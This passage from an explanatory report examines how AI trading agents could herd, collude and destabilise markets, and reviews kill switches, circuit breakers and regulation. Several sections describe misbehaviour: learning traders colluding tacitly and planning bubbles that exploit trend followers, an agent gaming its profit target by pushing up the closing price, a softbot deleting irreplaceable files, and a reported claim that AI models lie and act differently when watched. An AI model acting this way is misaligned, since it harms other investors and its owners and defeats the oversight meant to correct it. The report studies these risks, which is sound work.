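Here N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's actions, and ρ is the average correlation between two agents. The first term shrinks as N grows. The second doesn't depend on N, so adding agents can't bring the total below it.

Fast market makers would have to buy the excess shares. In the earlier example of a $100 share, five market makers bought until they reached their limits. In that market, net sales of 3,200 shares would lower the price by about 30 cents, and net sales of 7,400 would lower it by about $1.10. Net sales of 10,000 would also trigger the stop-loss orders and lower the price by $3.25. The agents could therefore cause a crash even if each took a minute to decide.

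### Do language models follow the crowd?

Traders may sell together because they copy one another or because they draw the same conclusion from the same facts. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tested for copying by repeating a 2009 laboratory experiment. Language models took the place of the original 32 finance professionals and received matching instructions.

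Each participant receives a private hint about whether an asset's value is high or low, and can also see earlier trades. A simplified version shows when copying makes sense. Suppose the asset is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing, and each hint is right 70% of the time. Two people have just bought, which suggests that both received high hints, but yours is low. Your hint cancels out one of theirs, so the asset is worth $70 on average.

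If the two purchases have already raised the price to $84, the value that two good hints justify, you should follow your own hint and sell. If the price has risen only to $60, you should ignore your hint and buy.

Hansen and Lee call a decision rational if it follows the private hint. They found that the models followed the hint more often than the professionals did.

| | Professionals | Language models |
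|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the private hint | 46–51% | 61–97% |
| Decisions that relied on other people's trades instead | About 20% | 0–9% |

The ranges cover different versions of the experiment, and the models' figures are averages over four models. When the models did ignore their hints, they traded against the crowd.

The models relied too much on their hints and missed profits when other people's trades contained useful information. Hansen and Lee then gave them extra guidance on maximising profit, which the professionals had never received. With this guidance, the models used other people's trades when that was profitable, although they still tended not to follow the crowd. A firm would probably tune a real trading agent for profit too, so the models' default behaviour may understate how much real agents would copy other traders.

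The models did well when the hints used green for a high value and red for a low one, but made very few rational decisions when the colours were reversed. Chinese trading screens use the reversed colours, showing rising prices in red. Many agents relying on the same colour convention could make the same mistake without copying each other.

The experiment didn't involve speed, because nobody gained by answering first. It also used models from 2024 and early 2025, which are much weaker than current ones.

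### More capable models make more similar choices

The participants in Hansen and Lee's experiment had different hints, which gave them a reason to disagree. Ross and colleagues instead gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations, which varied in how far the share's price was from its value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model responded to each situation five times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

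The researchers then removed the part of each answer explained by the gap between price and value. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, every competent trader should buy, and their agreement corrects the price. The rest of the answer reflects other things, such as a recent price rise or a gloomy analyst. If many agents share these responses, they can push the price away from the share's value.

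Pairs of more capable models had more similar leftover responses. Ross and colleagues measured capability with two general tests of language models, not with tests of trading. Together, capability and coming from the same company explained 48% of the variation in similarity between pairs with one test and 58% with the other. Coming from the same company made no significant difference, so firms wouldn't necessarily become more diverse as a group by buying models from different suppliers.

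The researchers estimate that the average of the leftover responses from even an unlimited number of models would have about half the variance of a single model's. This roughly matches the case in the earlier table of agents' orders where the correlation is 0.5.

The link with capability is less certain than it appears from the statistics. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model can affect many of the data points. Noise could also explain some of the link. If weaker models answer less consistently, their answers will match other models' answers less closely, and averaging five answers only partly corrects for this.

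### The same agreement, with true and false information

Ross and colleagues also put language models into a simulated market for one share, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The share's true value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds, and fell to $90 after two thirds. The agents received a roughly accurate estimate of this value.

As agents replaced random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. When all the traders were agents, the average gap was between $1.33 and $2.10, depending on the model. The agents' similarity helped because they all traded in the direction that corrected the price.

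In another version, every agent also read eight market comments per round. The agents placed all their orders in the right direction when the comments were mixed, but only 42% to 68% of them, depending on the model, when all eight comments claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high.

Suppose a share trades at $100 when its true value rises to $120. An agent that believes the comments lowers its estimate from $120 to between $92 and $96, concludes that the share is too expensive, and sells. The other agents read the same comments and do the same, so they push the price down when it should rise. If the agents had made independent mistakes, some would have guessed too high and others too low, and the errors would have partly cancelled out.

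When all the traders were AI agents, the false comments made the average gap between price and value five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the wrong direction most often, but three models are too few to show a trend.

This was an unusually severe test. The comments were unanimous in every round and told the agents to use the lower value, so agents that followed them were partly obeying an instruction. Each version ran only three times for each combination of model and share of agents. But even without false information, the agents' similarity made prices more volatile as their share of the market grew. Some of that volatility was useful, since a price has to move when the true value changes.

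The market worked in rounds and didn't reward speed, so the results are most relevant to agents that have seconds or minutes to read the news, like those that sold on a fake headline in Wang and Saxena's experiments.

### Who leaves the fund first?

Language models don't always agree, even when they have identical instructions. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had the models choose between taking money out of a mutual fund early and staying until its investment paid off. They gave the same choice to learning traders, programs that find their strategy by trial and error.

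When many investors leave, the fund may have to sell assets at poor prices, which hurts those who stay. Each investor therefore has to guess what the others will do. All the programs left when the investment was weak and stayed when it was strong. When it is neither weak nor strong, the best choice is to do what the others do.

In these middle cases, learning traders settled on a common cut-off, so they all left or all stayed. The language models split because they made different guesses about each other. The language models became more consistent when each received a slightly different private estimate of the investment's quality. A model with a low estimate could expect others to have low estimates too, which gave it a better basis for guessing what they would do.

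These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues. Models may agree on a share's value because they evaluate the same evidence in similar ways, but still disagree on a question that has no single right answer.

Learning traders had a different problem when the investment could default. Suppose leaving always pays $1.00, while staying pays $1.20 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, an average of $1.08. Staying is the better choice on average. A learning trader that knows this average starts by staying, and moves its estimate halfway towards each new result:

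- After one default, its estimate for staying falls from $1.08 to $0.54, so it starts leaving.
- If it later tries staying again and this goes well, the estimate rises to $0.87, which is still below $1.00.
- Only after a second good result does the estimate reach about $1.04.

A trader that rarely experiments may take a long time to try staying twice. If it overestimates the value of staying, it keeps staying and sees results that correct the estimate, but if it underestimates that value, it leaves and stops collecting the evidence it needs. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. In their simulations, the effect made learning traders leave even when the investment was strong enough to justify staying. The language models avoided this mistake because they compared average returns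 instead of learning from bad luck.

Investors usually decide whether to leave a fund over hours or days, so this experiment is even further from the speed race. The hot stove effect could also affect millisecond traders that learn from experience, but the experiment doesn't test that.

### How two traders learn to hold back

AI traders can also learn that they earn more by competing less. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies speculators who know something about an asset's value that the rest of the market doesn't. Their purchases raise the price, so they profit most if they all buy cautiously.

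Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112. The price rises by $1 for every 100 shares they buy, and both pay the final price.

| | Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 and 400 | $108.00 | $1,600 each |
| Both hold back | 300 and 300 | $106.00 | $1,800 each |
| One breaks ranks | 450 and 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

Both speculators are better off if they both hold back, but either could earn $225 more by abandoning that restraint once. To prevent this, people might make an illegal agreement. Dou and colleagues first studied this kind of market in theory, then replaced the speculators with trading programs that learn. The programs sustained profits above the competitive level without an agreement, communication or an intention to collude.

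They did so in two ways. In the first, traders treat the price as a warning. When one trader in the example stops holding back, the price ends up above $106. The other can respond by buying 400 shares in each of the next few rounds. If the first trader does the same, both then earn $1,600 a round, $200 less than if they had kept holding back. Two such rounds cost the first trader more than the $225 it gained. A learning trader doesn't need to understand this as punishment, as long as it finds over many rounds that large orders tend to lead to lower profits later.

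This stops working when other investors trade large amounts at random, because a high price may then have nothing to do with the rival. But random trading creates a second route to collusion. A large order loses a lot when the price happens to move the wrong way, so after such losses a learning trader may rarely try large orders again. This bias closely resembles the hot stove effect. If all the traders develop it, they all place smaller orders. In slides for a central banking conference, Goldstein (2026) calls the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

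Either way, other investors are worse off. In the example, the price stops at $106 instead of $108 although the share is worth $112, so it reflects less of what the traders know. Goldstein also reports lower liquidity. In a paper for the same conference, Goldstein argues that testing each algorithm alone can't reveal this problem, because each one learns from a market made up partly of the others.

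Anand and colleagues cite other researchers' studies in which learning programs colluded in auctions and in setting prices for goods, and one in which language models learned to keep prices high.

### What the artificial market leaves out

According to Fair Observer, Dou said that the simulated market captures important features of real ones, including unequal information and the effect of trades on prices. But it is a simplified market in which a fixed group of speculators trades repeatedly. In a real market, another firm that knew the share was worth $112 could see it trading at $106 and buy. Conditions also change, and may do so before programs have time to settle into a pattern.

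The assumption that there are only a few traders is fairly realistic, since six firms won most of the races for stale quotes in London. But traders have less reason to hold back in a race, because a rival then takes the whole trade. Collusion seems more likely where traders choose how much to buy or how wide to set a spread.

Trading programs that learn could be fast enough for these markets. Once a simple one is trained, it only has to look up the best action for the current situation, which a chip can do in microseconds. The simulations of collusion between such programs are therefore more relevant to fast trading than the experiments with language models. But the simulations have no order book and no race to be first, so they don't show whether collusion would occur at that speed.

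### Programs that plan a bubble

The learning traders in the first study could react to past prices. Dou, Goldstein and Ji have since studied traders that also plan ahead. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes a market with three important groups: speculators with better information, investors who buy after a price has risen, and traders who could bet against a bubble but have limited means to do so.

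Suppose a share is worth $100. The speculators buy 1,000 shares at an average of $102, which raises the price to $104. Trend followers notice the rise and buy too, raising the price to $110. The speculators then sell their 1,000 shares at an average of $107, for a profit of $5,000. The price falls back to $100, and the trend followers lose money.

The first step, paying $102 for a share worth $100, is an immediate loss, so a program takes it only if it plans for how the purchase will change what other people do. According to Goldstein's slides, the programs learned to buy aggressively together and then sell together, which produced bubbles followed by crash-like reversals. The scheme also works in reverse, with the speculators selling first and buying back after a crash.

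In October, Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) described this as a way for AI speculators to manipulate trend followers. The description is fair, but the model assumes there will be trend followers to exploit. Real trend followers might change their rules after losing money a few times, and anyone with enough capital could sell into the bubble.

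The study also used learning algorithms as planners, not language models. An agent built on a language model might not find the same scheme, even though the study calls planning the core technology behind AI agents.

The scheme could take months or milliseconds, depending on how quickly the trend followers react. A very fast version would resemble Navinder Sarao's fake sell orders, which were also meant to provoke other programs. But a planning program would profit from real trades, so a ban on orders that the trader intends to cancel wouldn't stop it.

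### Making the profit the wrong way

A program can also serve its owner badly by doing exactly what its target rewards. Suppose an AI agent holds 100,000 shares, and its owner measures its profit each day using the closing price. Just before the close, the agent buys 5,000 more shares, which pushes the price up by ten cents. The purchase costs about $250 more than it would have at the earlier price, but it adds $10,000 to the recorded value of the original holding.

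The owner wanted the agent to choose good investments and never told it to manipulate the closing price, but its target didn't rule that out. A learning trader could find this trick by accident and repeat it because it worked. A language model could work it out in advance, or might recognise it as manipulation and refuse. A position limit might not prevent it, since the extra purchase is only 5% of the holding.

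Weld and Etzioni described an older version of this problem in 1994, when their imagined softbot freed disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. Owners can forbid the tricks they think of, but a capable agent may find others.

Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that supervising an AI agent poses a different problem from supervising an employee. An employee may know more than the boss, but they can discuss the work in terms that both understand. An AI agent may use concepts that have no human equivalent, so its owner can't fully specify its goals or check them from outside. Brunnermeier adds that prices may become harder to interpret if people can't work out why agents trade. These arguments are theoretical, and they apply much less to a fixed-rule program, because its owner can read the rule.

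In June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England compared AI models to teenagers, saying they lie about what they have done and act differently when someone is watching, according to Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*. If trading agents did this, tests before launch would be a poor guide to how they would later trade.

Trading experiments provide less evidence for this danger than for the other two. It could arise at any speed, but a fast agent could repeat a profitable trick thousands of times before anyone looked, and people would have more chances to notice a bad trade if the agent were slow. However, programs that have to be faster are usually simpler, which gives them fewer ways to do something their owners don't expect.

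### The case for calmer markets

AI agents might also be less dangerous than the human traders they replace. The professionals in the 2009 experiment relied on other people's trades more often than the models did. Hansen and Lee suggest that more reliance on AI advice could mean fewer bubbles. They also cite an experiment by Henning and colleagues in which language models that traded with each other kept prices close to the asset's true value, which people in such markets often fail to do.

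Diversity among AI agents could also make fast markets less dangerous. In Johnson and colleagues' model, simple programs crowded into the same strategies because they had few to choose from. An AI agent can consider far more information and strategies. Agents with different owners, goals and time horizons might then often trade with each other instead of all selling at once.

Whether this happens depends on what the agents choose, not on how many options they have. Ross and colleagues tested models that could have responded to the same situation in many ways, but the more capable ones tended to respond alike. Giving the models different goals and private information would probably make their responses less similar, but the researchers didn't test by how much.

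Agents may also make markets calmer on most days but crises worse. Anand and colleagues cite theoretical work by Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann in which AI's speed and reliance on common data make the change from calm to crisis more abrupt. A market with fewer bubbles would have fewer reasons to crash, but a false report that most agents believed could still make them all sell within a minute. The simulations fit this pattern, since the same models improved prices when the comments were true and badly distorted them when the comments were false.

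### What worries the Bank of England

In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He named herding as a possible future risk.

In a 2024 speech, Hall described two main risks of "deep trading agents", which use large neural networks to choose trades. According to Financial Institutions News' *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*, he said such agents could make markets brittle and highly correlated, and that their incentives could diverge from those of regulators and the public.

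Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in *Principals and Agents* (Bank of England, *Speeches*), a speech to a workshop on quantitative finance. In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent. Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). The threat to liquidity matters most for fast markets. If similar agents decided when to stop quoting, they might all withdraw at once, as many market makers did in May 2010.

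Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, individually and in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported the committee's concern that agents at different institutions could respond to similar information in similar ways. Deposits and investments might then move quickly, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent did what its owner intended.

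The committee judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited, and only 2% of firms in an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority reported agents with broad autonomy. Its concerns are therefore about what could happen as agents gain more authority, not about what caused recent market falls.

*Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November that agents could move customers' deposits faster than banks can respond. An agent that takes a minute to move someone's savings is far too slow to trade on an outdated price before it is updated, but if thousands of agents withdrew savings at that speed, a bank might need hours to raise enough cash.

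### Project Logos

The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, to test for herding. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes the test, a simulated financial market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The researchers will compare the models' decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules.

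The researchers want to know how language models acting as investment managers interpret information, divide money among investments and respond to constraints over time. They will also look for conditions that make the managers' decisions more or less alike. For example, they could give every manager the same news, then give each one different news, and see how much the similarity falls. Managers that follow fixed rules are a useful comparison because they can also sell together, for instance when they all have the same risk limit. If both groups sold together equally often, language models might not be the main problem.

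BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results, and Business Quarter said in late November that it was still under way. Portfolio managers usually make decisions over days or weeks, so the project is not designed to study trading in milliseconds. To find out whether slow agents can set off a fast crash, researchers would also need to include market makers that react in microseconds and stop buying when they reach their limits.

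## Which safeguards act quickly enough?

Only another program can stop a softbot's first bad order, by checking it before it leaves the firm or its broker. Slower safeguards can still limit the damage if something faster keeps it small until they act. The table lists the main safeguards from fastest to slowest, with American figures for the two that exchanges run.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | What it does | How fast it acts | What it misses |
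|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | One order is too large or too far from the market price | Rejects the order | Under a microsecond on a chip | Acceptable orders that add up to too much |
| Position or loss limit | A total would exceed a set amount | Blocks further orders | Equally fast, if its data are current | Bad trades below the limit |
| Kill switch | A program or person decides that something is wrong | Cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones | Milliseconds once triggered, but a person may take minutes to decide | Completed trades |
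| Price band | A share's price moves too far within minutes | Blocks trades outside the band, then pauses trading | At once for each trade, after 15 seconds for a pause | Small or gradual falls |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | Halts all US share trading | Seconds | Crashes in single shares |
| Human investigation | An alert, a loss or a complaint | Finds the cause and sometimes cancels trades | Minutes to years | Whatever happens in the meantime |

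Cancelling trades rarely rescues the firm that made them. After Knight Capital's failure in 2012, exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the about 150 stocks involved.

### When every order passes but the total doesn't

Suppose a fault makes a program send an order to buy 900 shares at $50 every hundredth of a second. The firm allows at most 1,000 shares per order, so every order passes the size check.

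The firm also has a position limit of 5,000 shares. Five orders buy 4,500, and the limit blocks a sixth because it would bring the total to 5,400. The table compares the limit with slower ways to stop the program, assuming that sellers always have enough shares at $50.

| What stops the program | When | Shares bought | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A position limit | After 0.05 seconds | 4,500 | $225,000 |
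| An automatic kill switch, set off by an alert after five seconds | After 5 seconds | 450,000 | $22.5 million |
| A person who sees the same alert and takes 30 seconds to act | After 35 seconds | 3.15 million | $157.5 million |

The position limit works this well only if it counts each order as soon as the program sends it. If it counts purchases only after the exchange confirms them, and confirmations take a tenth of a second, the program can send 14 orders before the limit blocks one. The firm then owns 12,600 shares, two and a half times its limit. A broker's limit counts only the orders sent through that broker, so a firm that uses three brokers needs its own limit on the total.

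A program can also lose money without building up a position. If it repeatedly buys 900 shares at $50.01 and sells them at $49.99, it loses $18 each time but ends up with no shares, so the position limit never blocks it. At 50 round trips a second, it loses $54,000 a minute. A loss limit would catch this, but it needs correct prices. If the price feed fails, as it did before Citigroup's mistaken sale in 2022, the limit should block orders.

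### Turning a program off

Switching off a trading program can expose its owner to losses. Suppose a softbot buys $10 million of an S&P 500 fund in New Jersey and is about to sell futures in Chicago to offset the risk. If someone presses the kill switch between the two trades, the firm is left holding the fund without that protection, and a 2% fall before staff can sell would cost it $200,000.

Other traders also lose when a market maker switches off its program. In the earlier example of a $100 share, a sale of 10,000 shares lowered the price by $1.00 if all five market makers kept bidding. With one program off, the same sale would have lowered it by $1.25.

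People have a reason to hesitate before shutting down an AI system. One expert quoted in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* warned that taking a system offline in the middle of payments or fraud screening, with nothing to replace it, is an incident in itself. The expert recommended slowing the system down first, then restricting it, then requiring human approval, and stopping it completely only as a last resort.

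A trading firm could do something similar by allowing only orders that reduce its risk. The softbot in New Jersey could still sell its futures, but couldn't buy more of the fund. This depends on accurate records. If the fault is in the program that tracks the firm's positions, an order that seems to reduce the risk may increase it, so a complete stop is safer.

### What American, European and British rules require

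The United States puts the main duty on brokers. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5 for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers direct access. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) puts the duty on any investment firm that uses algorithmic trading. The table compares that regulation with the American rule as it appears in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011).

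| Duty | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on orders | Reject wrong prices or sizes and apparent duplicates | Limit each order's price, value and volume, and the number of messages |
| Limits on totals | Set credit or capital limits for each customer and for the broker | Set market and credit risk limits, and count every order as soon as it goes out |
| Repeated trades | No separate rule | Disable a strategy after a set number of executions until a designated person restarts it |
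| Testing | Review the controls at least once a year | Test programs away from the live market before release, and stress-test systems every year |
| Monitoring | Send surveillance staff immediate reports of trades | Watch trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| Kill switch | Not mentioned | Be able to cancel any or all waiting orders immediately |
| Approval | The chief executive certifies the controls every year | A person chosen by senior management approves each release or major update |

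The EU's annual stress test uses twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Firms must also be able to shut down a program without disrupting the market, and have a plan for the orders and positions it leaves behind. Britain has kept its own version of the regulation and last amended it in October 2025.

The EU's rule on repeated trades is well suited to a fault like Knight's because it makes the program stop before a person decides whether to restart it. Five-second alerts are less effective, as the $22.5 million in the table of stopping times shows. EU exchanges have the same deadline. The preamble to their regulation, on EUR-Lex, calls for alerts as close to instantaneous as technology allows and concludes that they must come within five seconds. An exchange that handles an order in microseconds could issue alerts much sooner.

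The American rule requires brokers to have direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so a customer's AI agent can't loosen them, however capable it is. Brokers must also test their controls periodically, and the chief executive's certificate relies on those tests, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guide from the American brokers' self-regulatory body. But the rule covers only securities, so it excludes the S&P 500 futures at the centre of the 2010 flash crash. It was also already in force when Knight failed, and required limits don't help if a firm connects them to the wrong account or to nothing.

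### Price bands for a single share

Checks inside a firm can't stop a crash that many firms cause together, so exchanges have their own limits. American exchanges introduced Limit Up–Limit Down after the 2010 crash. It calculates each share's average trade price over the previous five minutes and blocks trades too far from that average. For shares above $3, the limit is usually 5% above or below the average for large companies and 10% for others. The limits are wider for cheaper shares, and some double near the end of the day.

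If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody can sell them below $95. If the lowest ask drops to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes, then restarts with an auction. The pause gives people, as well as programs, time to look for news and place bids.

The band moves with the average price, so it doesn't stop a steady decline. A share that loses 4% every five minutes could fall 39% in an hour without a pause in trading. Most mini flash crashes also stay within the band. In 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds, well within what would now be a 5% band.

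Trading pauses can themselves cause problems when many happen at once. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, most of them exchange-traded funds. A market maker normally prices such a fund by adding up the value of the fund's holdings, and trades those holdings to offset its own risk. With some of the holdings paused, market makers could not reliably price the funds or offset their risk, and some funds traded far below the value of what they owned.

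The bands also depend on software. In June 2024, a fault in the system that published them allowed Berkshire Hathaway's A shares to trade at about $185 instead of more than $600,000. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades.

In Europe, each exchange chooses its own limits. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to publish their policies for preventing disorderly trading, but lets them keep the exact settings of their volatility controls secret. This secrecy makes it harder for traders to plan around a halt, for example by rushing to sell just before it.

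### Halting the whole market

American exchanges stop trading in all shares when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close:

- A 7% fall stops trading for 15 minutes.
- A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes.
- A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

The first two don't apply after 3:25 pm, and each can happen only once a day.

The 7% halt came into use four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

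| Date | Time of the halt | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | 5.2% |

A working group from the exchanges and the securities industry concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. The index never fell to the 13% level, which is consistent with that view. But it closed more than 7% down on three of the four days, and nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. A pause can reverse a crash caused only by programs reacting to each other, as the five-second pause in Chicago probably did in 2010, but these falls had outside causes, including the pandemic, that a pause couldn't remove.

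China's circuit breaker took effect in January 2016 and lasted four trading days. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. On 4 January, the index was down 5% soon after 1 pm, and down 7% about six minutes after trading restarted. On 7 January, it fell 5% within 12 minutes of the start of continuous trading, and was down 7% within about two minutes of the restart. The regulator suspended the scheme that night.

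The Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two American ones. The Chinese thresholds were also low for a market that had fallen more than 5% on several days in 2015. Once trading restarted on 7 January, anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to think they had only minutes left.

### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

Suppose a fund wants to sell 12,000 shares over the next hour, or 200 a minute. If it expects a halt in ten minutes that will last all day, it has to sell 1,200 a minute to finish in time. In a market where selling 1,000 shares lowers the price by ten cents, its sales now lower the price by 12 cents a minute instead of 2, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

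*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows that the possibility of a trading halt can make one more likely, even without deadlines or panic. In its model, optimistic investors borrow money to buy shares from pessimistic ones. They can't sell during a halt, however bad the news, so they have to reduce their borrowing before it begins. The pessimists buy the shares, but only at a lower price. The possibility of a halt therefore lowers the price and makes it more volatile, which makes a halt more likely. The model leaves out the main argument for halts, which is that buyers need time to arrive.

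The evidence on price limits and trading pauses is mixed. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), Cho, Russell and colleagues studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited how far each share could move in a day. Prices clearly accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence that they did so near the lower limit was weak. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) examined pauses in single shares on Nasdaq. Traders changed their behaviour when they expected a pause, and the pauses helped prices reflect information. But volatility and spreads were higher afterwards, so the pauses didn't calm the market.

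The trading halts of March 2020 are not enough to answer the question, because the market approached the threshold during the day only on 18 March. On the three earlier days with halts, futures had already fallen 5% overnight, the most their rules allowed, and trading stopped within six minutes of the opening.

### A market-wide stop for AI

In a June 2026 speech, Breeden raised the possibility of new circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Seers, reporting for Reuters, called the speech a potential shift, because the Bank of England had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. In January, members of Parliament had criticised the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority for a "wait-and-see approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.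 Popowicz (2026) reports in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch in September.

American circuit breakers already halt all trading, including trading by AI agents, after a 7% fall. A new circuit breaker would be useful only if it acted earlier or more selectively. Acting earlier would cause more false alarms, and acting selectively would require identifying which orders come from AI agents. EU firms must already be able to identify the algorithm behind each order, but an exchange can't determine from that which algorithms use the same language model.

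Stopping only the agents could also remove buyers. If this switched off three of the five market makers in the earlier example, the 10,000-share sale would lower the price by $2.50 instead of $1.00. That drop would trigger the stop-loss orders, bringing the total fall to $3.25, even if the other two market makers never reached their limits. Banning further sales by agents that already hold shares might do less harm, but it would leave their owners unable to sell as the price fell.

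### Giving agents public goals

Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. One way would be to subtract a charge from an agent's measured profit whenever its trades push a falling price lower.

Suppose an agent expects to save $2,000 by selling 1,000 shares now, and the charge is $500 for every ten cents the sale lowers the price. With five market makers bidding, the sale lowers the price by ten cents, so the charge is $500 and the agent sells. With only one left, the sale lowers the price by 50 cents, so the charge is $2,500 and the agent waits. The charge therefore discourages selling most when the market is thinnest.

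But an agent that expected to save $3,000 would still sell, and an agent without the charge would sell before the others. Each firm would therefore have reason to leave the charge out unless regulators required everyone to include it. An agent might also avoid the charge by selling something it doesn't cover, such as a related future. An objective like this could supplement hard limits, but it would be a poor replacement for them.

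### Testing agents together

A firm can test whether its own agent obeys its limits, but herding appears only when many agents trade in the same market. The Bank of England hopes its simulations with the BIS and Germany's central bank will also help it evaluate safeguards. In its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, suggests testing how agents interact with other agents before and after release. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its testing programmes to collect the examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026).

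The result of such a test depends on the other traders in the simulated market. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, 100 DeepSeek agents rarely caused a crash after a fake headline, but 200 usually did. A regulator that tested only 100 would have approved an agent that was dangerous in larger numbers. An agent might also behave differently in a test than in real use. Firms can reduce both problems by releasing an agent with low trading limits and raising them gradually. EU rules already require firms to limit a new algorithm's orders, positions and number of trading venues before releasing it.

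### Who is allowed to stop an agent?

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run an Artificial Intelligence Consortium of experts from finance, technology and universities. One of its concerns is that agents could act faster than staff can escalate a problem to someone with the authority to deal with it. In the example of the 900-share orders, the program buys another $270 million of shares every minute while staff look for the right manager.

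Naming a responsible person can shorten the search for someone to act, but it doesn't make that person react faster. The FSB's consultation suggests recording who is responsible at each stage of a system's life and having people who didn't design the system monitor it. It also suggests requiring human approval for an agent's transactions above a certain value, and checking whether reviewers approve everything without thinking. For a fast trading program, the person in charge would have to authorise an automatic stop in advance and decide only when to restart.

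In its final guidance, published in October, the FSB tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a draft suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and instead warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. That change is sensible because firms can't count on an agent to use common sense as an employee would, so it needs limits that work even if it misunderstands an instruction. The guidance isn't binding, so its effect depends on national regulators.

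### What American regulators have done

American bank regulators revised their guidance on the risks of financial models in April 2026 but left out generative and agentic AI, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving", American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reported. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, said in a bulletin on the guidance that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of these systems. By June, OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking banks about AI kill switches during routine inspections, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026).

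In November, the OCC (2026) gave examiners a framework they could use to assess banks' AI agents, including those used in markets. It suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. A basic rule-following agent that can start transactions may therefore need more oversight than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

That is a good principle for fast trading, where the simplest programs often have the most freedom to act. But the framework gives examiners points to consider and doesn't set new limits that every bank must meet. It also applies only to banks, and most specialist high-frequency trading firms aren't banks. The main American safeguard for their share trading is still Rule 15c3-5, which regulators wrote before AI agents existed.
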